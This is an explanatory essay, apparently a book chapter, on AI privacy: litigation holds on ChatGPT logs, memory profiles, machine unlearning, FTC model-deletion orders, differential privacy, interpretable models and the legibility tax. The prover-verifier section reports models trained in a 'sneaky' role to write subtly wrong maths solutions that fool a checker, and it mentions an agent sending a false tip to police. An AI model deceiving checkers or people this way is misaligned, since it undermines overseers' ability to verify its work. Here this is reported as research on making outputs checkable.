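Even a perfect deletion tool doesn't help if a court forbids the company to use it. The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might delete those chats. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. These included temporary chats and chats users had deleted, both of which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days.

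OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. In October, Wang approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI went back to deleting chats, but it still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and keep preserving data from certain accounts the newspapers had flagged.

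A woman who deleted a chat about her sister's diagnosis that summer would have seen it disappear from her history while OpenAI kept a copy for a lawsuit that had nothing to do with her. The same can happen under the GDPR, which has an exception for legal claims. The order did not apply to business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data. As with Signal, never storing the data protected people better than a promise to delete it.

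The newspapers had a legitimate reason to want the logs, and they would have had much less evidence if the system had kept nothing. A redaction marker like the one Chen and colleagues tested can show an auditor that somebody deleted something, but it wouldn't have shown the newspapers whether ChatGPT had copied an article.

Companies face a smaller version of this conflict in their own records. Anthropic's audit logs for large organisations record when an administrator turns memory on or off, but not when an employee edits a memory. This protects the employee's privacy, but if Claude gave bad advice in March, an auditor might be unable to find out what its memory contained at the time.

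### What users lose without a profile

OpenAI has published the most direct figures on how much a profile helps. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT correctly used facts about the user 41.5% of the time with the 2024 list, 67.9% with the list and the first background process in 2025, and 82.8% with the 2026 system. Its score for following preferences rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 71.3% in 2026. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that its score for answers that depend on the passage of time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

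These gains are large, but they don't show how much inference contributed. OpenAI wrote the tests and compared whole systems from different years, rather than one system with and without inference. The 2024 list also missed many things that users had said outright, because nobody had told ChatGPT to remember them. A system that saved more statements and inferred nothing might achieve much of the same improvement.

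Chen and colleagues' results support this for simple facts, since storing raw messages gave slightly better recall than storing summaries. The loss is probably greater for preferences that users never state. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and ChatGPT with memory plans it around wildlife photography, quiet dinners and strong air conditioning. ChatGPT could do the same from a saved list if the user had thought to include all three preferences, but few people would.

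Turning inference off also spares users some mistakes. Woodward, a Google vice president, gives the example of a father with hundreds of photos at a golf course. Gemini may conclude that he loves golf, when in fact he goes because he loves his son. Venkatachary lists other mistakes, such as suggesting an anniversary dinner with a former partner, or recommending a steakhouse a week after the user said he doesn't usually eat steak. Google hasn't said how often these mistakes happen, so nobody can yet compare them with OpenAI's gains.

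Some users prefer the list even though ChatGPT remembers less with it. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user called the old list a "lightweight configuration layer" and a large part of why they chose ChatGPT over Claude. They valued the list because its contents stayed as written. OpenAI still lets some users switch back to it.

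## Whether data can be removed from a trained model

Training spreads each piece of a person's data over a huge number of weights, so the model has no single entry that a developer could delete if that person asked. If developers could remove data on request, they would have little reason to keep it out of training.

Suppose a developer trained a model on the woman's three remarks and she now wants them removed. The developer can retrain the model without them, which guarantees their removal but takes a lot of compute. Or it can adjust the finished model's weights, which takes less compute but makes the removal hard to verify.

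### Retraining part of the model

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training from scratch without the deleted data. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that researchers should use "unlearning" only for methods that aim to match, at least approximately, a model retrained without that data.

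Training from scratch meets the standard, but a single run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the data into separate shards and trains one model on each. The models never exchange information, and the system combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. When someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained that person's data.

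The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time, and saves the weights before adding each slice, so retraining can start from the last weights saved before the deleted data was added.

If there are N examples in S shards, and the developer handles K random deletions together, the expected number of examples to retrain on is

N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

With a million examples in 20 shards, one deletion means retraining on 49,999 examples, or 5% of the data. Slicing can save up to a third of that work on average. Twenty deletions affect about 13 of the 20 shards, which means retraining on about 641,000 examples. With 60 deletions the figure is about 954,000, which saves little compared with retraining from scratch. Deleting the woman's three remarks would mean retraining on about 143,000 examples if they had been assigned to shards at random, so it is better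 to keep each user's data in one shard.

Bourtoule and colleagues thought this would be good enough in practice, citing evidence that people ask for deletion of only about one data point in a million. The bigger problem was accuracy, since each model learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, retraining was 4.63 times faster on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photos in 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photos whose correct label was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

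Beyond 20 shards, even the simple tasks lost more than five points. More recently, *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reported a more gradual decline on three other small tasks. Each cell gives the accuracy and the time to retrain one shard.

| Shards | Predicting income from census data | Predicting forest type | Judging film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.30%, 6.1 ms | 71.99%, 3.379 s | 80.73%, 0.1947 s |
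| 50 | 83.32%, 2.2 ms | 71.46%, 0.160 s | 79.82%, 0.1050 s |
| 200 | 81.91%, 1.2 ms | 70.60%, 0.0256 s | 78.56%, 0.0035 s |

Bourtoule and colleagues could also recover much of the lost accuracy by starting every shard from a model already trained on public images. With ten shards, the accuracy loss on a set of 100 image categories was then about four points. But SISA can't delete anything from that starting model, which would hold most of a language model's knowledge.

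SISA is now mainly of historical interest for large language models. If a training run costs $200 million, retraining the model for one of 20 shards would still cost about $10 million, and every reply would require running all 20 models. Later researchers have divided the data more cleverly, or confined the deletable data to small add-on sets of weights called adapters. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the basic conflict between cost and scale remains.

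Another line of work keeps a single model and replays its training. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded which examples the model saw at each step, along with the random seeds and learning rates. To delete some examples, the software reloads a copy of the model saved before any of them appeared and repeats the rest of the training with those examples blanked out. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, every weight came out the same as in a separate run without the deleted examples.

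This proves that exact deletion is possible at that size, but it can require repeating most of the training. If m deleted examples are scattered at random, the developer has to replay about m/(m + 1) of the training, which is half for one example and 95% for 20. In the 2.8-billion-weight test, X deleted 5% of the examples, and the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. The guarantee also covered only a stage of further training of an existing model. The method needs the records and a suitable saved copy, so a developer has to plan for deletion before training.

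Even exact retraining can expose deleted data if an attacker has both the old and the new model. Wu and Pang (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, used the differences between the two models to extract deleted data, including data from a simulated set of medical diagnoses. A developer that has published its weights can't take the old copies back, so deleting data later could expose the people who asked for privacy.

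### Adjusting the finished weights

Most research on language models therefore uses approximate unlearning, which changes the existing weights. Many methods look for weights that minimise a sum of the form

λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r.

L_f is low when the model has lost the data to be deleted, and L_r is low when it still does well on everything else. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), explains that the developer chooses the two λ values to balance these aims. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, the developer runs training backwards on the text to be deleted, so that each adjustment makes the text less likely. Other methods scramble the model's internal numbers when the subject comes up, or train it to prefer a different answer.

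The standard tests differ in how much they can prove. TOFU uses 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, so researchers know that a model learned the facts from this set. They train a model on all 4,000, try to remove up to 400 with an unlearning method, and compare the result with a model trained only on the rest. For each question, they measure the probability each model assigns to the right answer relative to wrong ones, and check whether the two models' results have the same distribution.

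MUSE tests unlearning on news and books. It also compares the unlearned model with a retrained one to see whether an attacker could tell which texts the unlearned model was originally trained on. Other tests have no retrained model for comparison. WMDP, for example, only checks whether a model gets worse at questions about biological, chemical and computer attacks.

Yoon and colleagues object that many researchers now count any failure to give the right answer as forgetting. By that measure, a model that refuses every question about an author gets a perfect score, although a model that was never trained on text about him might guess some answers correctly. The same problem applies to the woman, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss her clearly behaves differently from one that was never trained on text about her.

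The evidence against approximate unlearning is strong. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) describes how models that pass the usual tests can still reveal the deleted information when someone rephrases the question or asks them to play a role. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which a little further training, or just storing the weights with less precision, restored supposedly forgotten information. Unlearning can also damage related knowledge that the developer meant to keep. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* notes that general test scores can stay high despite this damage, because the usual tests check subjects far from the deleted one.

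*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) compares eleven methods on the TOFU benchmark. It tests whether each method removed the target, whether it preserved other knowledge, whether an outsider could tell that something was missing, and whether the company could show evidence of the deletion. No method passed all four tests, but four passed three.

The proposed fix brought most of the scores close to those of a retrained model, but I doubt the woman would accept it as deletion. The company keeps the original model and uses it to draft every reply. If the original model assigns the draft a much higher probability than the unlearned model does, the company's software rejects the draft, and the original generates another without the same content words. This may stop her remarks from reaching users, but the company still has to keep and run the model that was trained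 on them.

The best result in favour of removal after training comes from a method that partly rebuilds the model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) starts with an ordinary unlearned model, damages a copy of its weights with random noise, and trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The copy is less likely to inherit knowledge that the unlearned model still has but no longer shows. More noise made the knowledge harder to bring back, but repairing the copy then took more computation. A modest amount of computation was enough to help when the target was a language, while arithmetic needed much more.

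A developer can make removal more robust by using more computation, although these tests removed whole skills rather than three remarks from one user. For now, approximate unlearning is a reasonable way to make a chatbot less likely to repeat something, but it doesn't justify training on data that would do serious harm if it resurfaced.

### What a model can still work out

Even if the developer retrained the model without the woman's remarks, a stranger could still give it the same three facts and ask what might be wrong with her. The model would probably guess coeliac disease, because it would have learned about the illness from other people and from medical texts.

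A central argument of *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) is that removing data from a model's training set is different from suppressing certain outputs, and that neither can replace the other. A model that has never seen a particular phone number may still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Filtering a model's answers may keep the number from ever appearing, but the model may still contain it.

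They also argue that developers often can't say what they would have to remove. To stop an image model from drawing Spider-Man, a developer could delete every official picture and still miss photos of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would be far too broad. A filter has the opposite problem, since it can't block Spider-Man without information about what he looks like.

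A skill is even harder to trace to its source. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer that trained a model on somebody else's worked mathematics problems without permission. After unlearning, the model can't reproduce the problems but is still good at mathematics. To find out whether that skill came from the problems, the developer would have to compare the model with one trained without them.

This argument is a serious objection to the promise that unlearning will protect privacy in general, but a weaker objection to deletion itself. The woman has a good claim to have her own remarks removed, but not to make a model forget what coeliac disease is. The argument also applies to not collecting the data in the first place, because a model developed without her remarks could make the same guess. To prevent the guess, the developer would have to limit what the model says about identifiable people,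 whether or not it was trained on their data.

### Models with removable parts

Some researchers avoid the problem of finding data in the weights by deciding in advance where it will go. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model in which each contributor's data affects a separate module. They began with a model trained on public text. A contributor, such as a news publisher, takes a copy of this model, freezes the existing weights and trains only a new module on its own data, so it never has to hand the data over.

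In the finished model, a small component called a router selects which modules process each piece of text. Each contributor trains its own row of the router along with its module. If a contributor withdraws, the developer removes its module and row without retraining the rest. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

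Researchers measured the loss in capability using four modules, for public text, mathematics, educational text and code. The comparison models had the same kind of architecture but were trained on all the data together.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, modules trained separately | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, with extra training of the router | 47.8 |
| Trained together, same computation but half the data | 46.3 |
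| Trained together, all the data but twice the computation | 51.5 |

The separable model was slightly better than an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation, and 3.7 points worse than one that used all the data and twice the computation. Because the extra router training uses public texts that contributors pick to resemble their private data, a contributor that wanted no trace to remain might prefer the version that scored 46.7. Running the model also takes more computation. A later version with three modules needed 2.5 times as much per answer as an ordinary model.

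Removing a module works well for a publisher whose licence runs out, but not for a user who wants her remarks removed. If her remarks shared a module with those of a million other users, the developer would have to retrain that module or discard it. Training a separate module for each user would be far too expensive. Removing a module also doesn't remove what the model learned from copies of the same text in the public data.

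The separation may be harder to preserve in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, tried to extend the design to these stages and found that freezing the shared weights made the modules much worse. They instead let each module's training change the shared weights, then averaged the results. Their model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 of one retrained on everything, though it was almost ten points worse at code. Their goal was to make modules easy to upgrade, and they did not promise clean deletion. Removing a module would leave its contribution in the averaged weights.

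Developers can also confine what a model learns about a subject to some of its weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, set aside some weights for biology while training a small model on Wikipedia. They let texts labelled as biology change only those weights, and switched the weights off when training on other subjects. After training, they set the weights to zero to remove the biology knowledge. What the model learned from unlabelled biology texts also tended to be stored in those weights, so the method still worked when the labels were imperfect.

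The researchers trained the models on biology again to test whether the knowledge was gone, and measured how much text each model needed to recover it. A model treated with an ordinary unlearning method needed 13 million tokens, or pieces of words. The model with the zeroed weights needed 92 million, about the same as models that had never seen the biology articles (85 to 92 million). The zeroed-we weights method slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. The model had only 254 million weights, so it is unclear how well the method would work in today's leading systems, which are much larger.

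These results undercut much of the argument that restraint is unnecessary because data can be deleted later. The methods that remove data most reliably all require the developer to accept a constraint before training, such as separate modules, saved copies or reserved weights. A developer that mixes everyone's data into one set of weights without these preparations can only unlearn it approximately or retrain the model completely. Preparation can substitute for leaving the data out, but it is also a kind of restraint, since the developer gives up some performance or convenience to keep the data removable.

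### Ordering a company to destroy the model

If nobody can remove the data, a regulator can order the company to delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first did this in 2019. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy any algorithms that came from the data "in whole or in part".

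In 2021 the FTC applied the remedy to Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had built with the pictures. According to a commentary by the lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, called this a course correction because the FTC had previously let offenders keep technology that got much of its value from improperly obtained data.

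More orders followed. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had collected data from children under 13 through a weight-loss app without their parents' consent. In 2022 the companies agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from that data. In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms it had developed from them.

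Deletion orders give companies a good reason to keep doubtful data out of training, partly because they are so expensive. A company can treat a fine as a business cost, but an order to destroy its model takes away what it gained from the data. The remedy is far too drastic for ordinary erasure requests, however. Bogen and colleagues think that destroying a model because one person asked for erasure would probably stretch the GDPR too far, since the model also learned from the data of thousands of other people or more.

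The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took a more flexible position in its Opinion 28/2024. It said a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting the data from it, or obtaining the data through ordinary questions, is insignificant, taking into account all the means people are reasonably likely to use. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, regulators can choose a proportionate response, such as a fine, a temporary restriction or deletion of part of the data. They can also order the developer to erase the model.

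Under this test, a company might avoid deletion by showing that its model doesn't reveal anyone's data. Reliable testing is therefore very valuable. A model that reveals a remark when someone rephrases the question should fail.

American regulators have since become less keen on the remedy. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that in December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because of the burden on AI innovation and weaknesses in the original complaint. That order had banned a tool for writing reviews and did not involve deleting a model. But *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said deleting data and algorithms was seen as one of "the more extreme measures". Enforcement in Europe has been uncertain too. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024,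 but the company successfully challenged the decision in court.

Regulators also have to decide how often to check that companies delete data when asked. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a company and an auditor. The company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn the data, and the auditor chooses how many tests to run. If any test fails, the company pays a fine and has to unlearn properly. The company's loss of performance is proportional to η²/ε, where η is the share of its data it has to delete and a lower ε means stricter unlearning. Doubling η quadruples the loss, while halving ε doubles it.

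As deletion requests increase, the company is tempted to unlearn less thoroughly. This makes its failures easier to detect, so the auditor may do best with fewer tests. Lin and colleagues also find that announcing the number of tests in advance is more cost-effective than keeping it secret, because the company adjusts its behaviour to a commitment it can see. The formula comes from a theory that assumes a much simpler training problem than training a large neural network. It also assumes that weak unlearning is easier to catch, but a language model can pass the usual tests and still reveal the data when someone words the question differently.

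## How much accuracy and usefulness is lost

Lin and colleagues had to assume a formula for what a company loses through strict unlearning. Researchers have measured the loss from several other kinds of restraint by running the same task with and without each one. These include using less data about each person, limiting what a model memorises about anyone, using only models that people can read, and training a model to give answers that others can check. The measured losses range from nothing to most of a model's score.

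### Recommending films from fewer ratings

*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) tested how many film ratings a recommender needs from each person. The study used data from about 2,500 users of the website MovieLens, each with at least 45 ratings. The recommender had the full histories of 70% of these users. For each of the other 30%, it received between one and 100 ratings and had to predict ratings it hadn't received.

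They tried two standard methods. Nearest neighbours finds the 30 people whose ratings most resemble the user's and averages their ratings of a film, giving more weight to the closest matches. Matrix factorisation describes each film and each user with 30 numbers and predicts a high rating when the two sets fit together well.

Matrix factorisation had a typical error of 0.818 stars, on a scale from half a star to five stars, when it used all the ratings. The error rose to 0.828 with 15 randomly chosen ratings per user and to 0.876 with only one, even though using one rating left out 99% of the data it would otherwise have used about that person. The error for nearest neighbours rose more, from 0.915 with all the ratings to 0.963 with 15 and 1.062 with one.

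The losses are small partly because of the setting. About 61% of all ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4 stars, so even a crude guess is rarely far off. The software could also still learn from the complete histories of most other users. The experiment therefore shows that one person can hold back data with little loss when most people don't, but not that everyone could.

Which ratings the software kept also mattered. When matrix factorisation was given only a user's 15 favourite films, its error rose to 0.999, worse than with one random rating, probably because it had no data on what the user disliked.

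The GDPR limits personal data to what is "necessary", and Biega and colleagues showed that this could mean two quite different things. Let L(u, k) be the extra error for user u when the company keeps only k of her ratings, and let λ be the largest loss anyone considers acceptable. The company could look for the smallest k that satisfies

average over users of L(u, k) ≤ λ,

or for the smallest k that satisfies

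L(u, k) ≤ λ for every user u.

The average loss was easy to keep low, but some individuals lost a lot. Losses varied most among people with few ratings and people with unusual tastes. They also tended to be larger for users whose predictions had been most accurate with full data. The system had served these users well, although Biega and colleagues interpreted the result as harm to people it already served badly. With nearest neighbours and three ratings per user, the user characteristics they measured explained at most about 10% of the variation in losses, so a company would struggle to predict who would lose the most.

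*What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) separates the data a system needs to make a recommendation from the data it needs for training. Biega and colleagues cut only the data about the people receiving recommendations, so their result doesn't show how much performance is lost by training on less data.

On average, Google's advertisers also lost little when coarse topics and other signals replaced cookies, and Chen and colleagues' assistant lost little when it worked from key facts instead of raw messages.

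### Limiting what a model can memorise about one person

A company that collects less data can still train a model that memorises what remains. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on this. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible trained models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Suppose D includes the woman's remark about her sister and D′ doesn't. The inequality means that training with the remark can't make any outcome much more likely than training without it. A smaller ε makes this limit stricter, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If both were zero, no record could affect the model at all, so it would learn nothing.

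Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the remark was in the training data. Ignoring δ, examining the finished model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the examiner's estimate can rise to 52%. With ε = 2 it can reach 88%, and with ε = 8 it can reach 99.97%, which is almost no limit. Real attacks usually fall far short of these theoretical maximums.

Developers usually do this by changing how the model learns. At each step, the software works out how each training example would change the weights, caps the size of each change, sums the changes and adds random noise. The model will still learn a pattern that thousands of examples share, but it probably won't learn a fact that appears in only one.

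*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model with a billion weights, trained this way from the start with ε no higher than 2. Spreading the noise over more examples reduces the damage it does, so each training step used about 518,000 examples. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed roughly 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the dataset.

VaultGemma scored 51.8% on easy science questions, against 71.3% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size. On a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, the scores were 39.1% and 61.0%. The gap was widest on trivia questions, where VaultGemma scored 11.2% and Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8%. This makes sense because a trivia answer may appear in only a few documents, and the method treats it much like a private remark.

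Google's researchers estimated that VaultGemma was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Some of the gap probably comes from VaultGemma's training recipe, which was older than Gemma 3's.

In return, the model repeated none of its training text in Google's tests. The researchers gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some of the text.

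The guarantee applies to each 1,024-token stretch of text, which is less than most people would assume a privacy guarantee covers. Some documents appear in the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. If the woman's remark appeared in two stretches, the limit for the pair would be e⁴, or about 55, instead of e², or about 7. If she had mentioned her sister's illness in a hundred messages, she would have almost no protection under the guarantee.

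*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, reporting results for the same model, Llama 3.2 1B, after further training with and without differential privacy. With differential privacy at ε = 3, its accuracy at sorting news stories by topic fell from 90.1% to 75.3%. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79.5% to 46.2%, where guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%.

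Relaxing the privacy guarantee to ε = 8 raised these scores only to 77.1% and 48.3%. Most of the loss came from adopting differential privacy at all, so a developer has little reason to choose the weaker guarantee within this range. But these models are all small, so the figures may be a poor guide to how much a leading model would lose.

### Using only models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin argued for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), calling it a "myth" that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. Her claim mainly concerns data tables with meaningful columns, such as a person's age or number of missed payments.

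Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It estimates whether someone will be arrested again, and calculating it takes more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compared it with three rules that a program called CORELS had found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
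- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else, they predict no arrest. The two methods had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. The short one also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

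The COMPAS example is limited evidence about complexity. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and people could probably read it if the company published it. So secrecy didn't make COMPAS more accurate, but the example doesn't compare a readable model with a complex one learned from data. For that comparison, Rudin relies on other studies of reoffending, which found little difference in accuracy between the two.

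In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain why simple models might do so well. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on events that no application form records, such as a divorce next year. When outcomes are this noisy, a very complex model starts fitting chance patterns in the data, and many different models predict about equally well.

Each possible model can be treated as a point, with similar models close together. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ (unrelated to the δ in differential privacy). If k non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the region of good models, each ball contains a simple model, so at least k simple models are good. This region tends to be larger when the problem is noisier.

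How much accuracy is lost depends largely on whether a simple model can perform about as well as a complex one. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models, which score each variable separately and add up the scores, lose performance when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many variables. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that accuracy and readability conflict only when none of the accurate models is readable. Whether this is the case has to be checked for each dataset.

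In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems and accepts that extremely complex networks dominate work on images and language. A photo of a chair always contains a chair, so extra complexity can keep improving the answer. Her argument therefore offers little support to anyone who wants a fully readable AI assistant.

### Evidence from credit scoring

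Lending is within Rudin's limits, and researchers studying it have found both kinds of result. They usually report AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

On data that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition, Rudin and colleagues report an AUC of 0.806 for a readable additive model. The best complex model scored 0.799, an eight-layer neural network scored 0.792, and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, scored 0.789. These differences are smaller than the variation between test runs, so the readable model lost no measurable accuracy. The competition's organisers hadn't expected this and had asked entrants to build a complex model and explain it afterwards.

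On Taiwanese credit card data, boosted trees did much better than logistic regression, the lending industry's usual readable method. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.775 for boosted trees and 0.719 for logistic regression. It also cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which combinations of models consistently gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC.

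Rudin could reply that logistic regression is too weak a benchmark. It forces the score to rise or fall steadily with a variable such as age. An additive model can let the risk drop and then level off, and people can still read it. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) supports her. A version of logistic regression that used the daily course of a borrower's behaviour scored 0.8996, against 0.8940 for boosted trees and 0.8902 for the plain version. Its lead over boosted trees wasn't statistically significant, but it showed no loss of accuracy.

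However, the improvement came mainly from the daily detail. With month-end data, the same readable method scored 0.8920, not significantly different from plain logistic regression. A lender who wants a readable model may therefore have to collect more data about each borrower. People who favour restraint often want both readable models and data minimisation, but this result suggests they can't always have both without losing accuracy.

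In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) found a larger gap in American data. Their complex model had an average AUC of about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for a widely used credit score. The credit score put 41% of consumers in a risk category that didn't match their actual chance of default. But the company behind the score keeps its method secret and may have imposed extra requirements on it, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap a well-designed readable model would close.

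Broader comparisons don't settle the argument either. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets and got the best results by combining many models into a system nobody could read. They ranked the models with Elo ratings, as in chess, which depend on how often one model beats another but not by how much. A complex model can therefore rank first with gains too small to matter.

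*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an older comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks. The main readable method trailed the best complex one by an average of less than 5% in accuracy and 0.1 in AUC. The review calls this gap modest, though an AUC loss close to 0.1 would be serious for a lender.

Readable models can also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that the ones designed to keep the model short took significantly longer to train. Rudin acknowledges this extra work but thinks it is worthwhile for important decisions.

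### Training answers to be checkable

People can read a large language model's answers, even though they can't read the model itself the way a loan officer reads a scorecard. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested what is lost by making those answers easy to check, using primary-school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family.

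OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that a model rewarded only for correct answers became much more accurate, but its working grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had with the original model's solutions.

The researchers then trained the model against a checker, a much smaller model that learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They told the large model to be either helpful or sneaky, and rewarded it for convincing the checker with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. After each round, they trained a new checker on the latest sneaky solutions.

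The tricks became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as nine but then gave nine times five as 36. The arithmetic in a later one was all correct, but it used five times Aliya's age for Shawna, which made her father 75 instead of 45.

By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as the original model's. But the model had gained only half as much accuracy as one trained purely for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two models' scores at 60% and 80%, respectively.

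Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by using two models. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solution in a form that a checker can follow, and must keep the solver's answer. On similar problems, with a much weaker starting model, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%. Their own version of the older method scored 22.3%, though they suspect this was partly because the model had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

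They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, so it's too early to say that the tax is gone. The translator's proof can also show that an answer is right without showing how the solver reached it. That is enough for a maths problem, but an investigator trying to find out why an agent sent a false tip to the police needs to be able to read the model's original reasoning. Keeping that reasoning readable involves a separate loss, the monitorability tax.

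### The results side by side

The table gives one or two results for each kind of restraint. Higher numbers are better, except for errors measured in stars, where lower is better.

| Task | Restraint | Without it | With it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting film ratings, matrix factorisation | 15 ratings per user | 0.818 stars | 0.828 stars | Biega and colleagues |
| Predicting film ratings, nearest neighbours | One rating per user | 0.915 stars | 1.062 stars | Biega and colleagues |
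| Answering trivia questions | Differential privacy, ε ≤ 2, compared with a newer ordinary model | 39.8% | 11.2% | *VaultGemma* |
| Sorting news stories | Differential privacy in further training, ε = 3 | 90.1% | 75.3% | *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* |
| Predicting default, FICO data | Readable additive model | AUC 0.799 | AUC 0.806 | Rudin and colleagues |
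| Predicting default, Taiwanese data | Logistic regression | AUC 0.775 | AUC 0.719 | Kanziga and colleagues |
| School maths, GPT-4 family | Training for checkable solutions | 80% | 60% | Kim and Lee, on the 2024 experiment |
| School maths, Llama 2 | Separate translator | 57.0% | 56.9% | Kim and Lee |

### Who bears the loss

Nearly all these figures are averages, and an average can hide a complete failure for a small group. About 1% of people have coeliac disease. Suppose a health assistant gives good advice to 90% of users, whether or not they have the disease, and a restraint then makes it fail everyone who has it. Its overall score falls only from 90% to 89.1%, which a company might call negligible.

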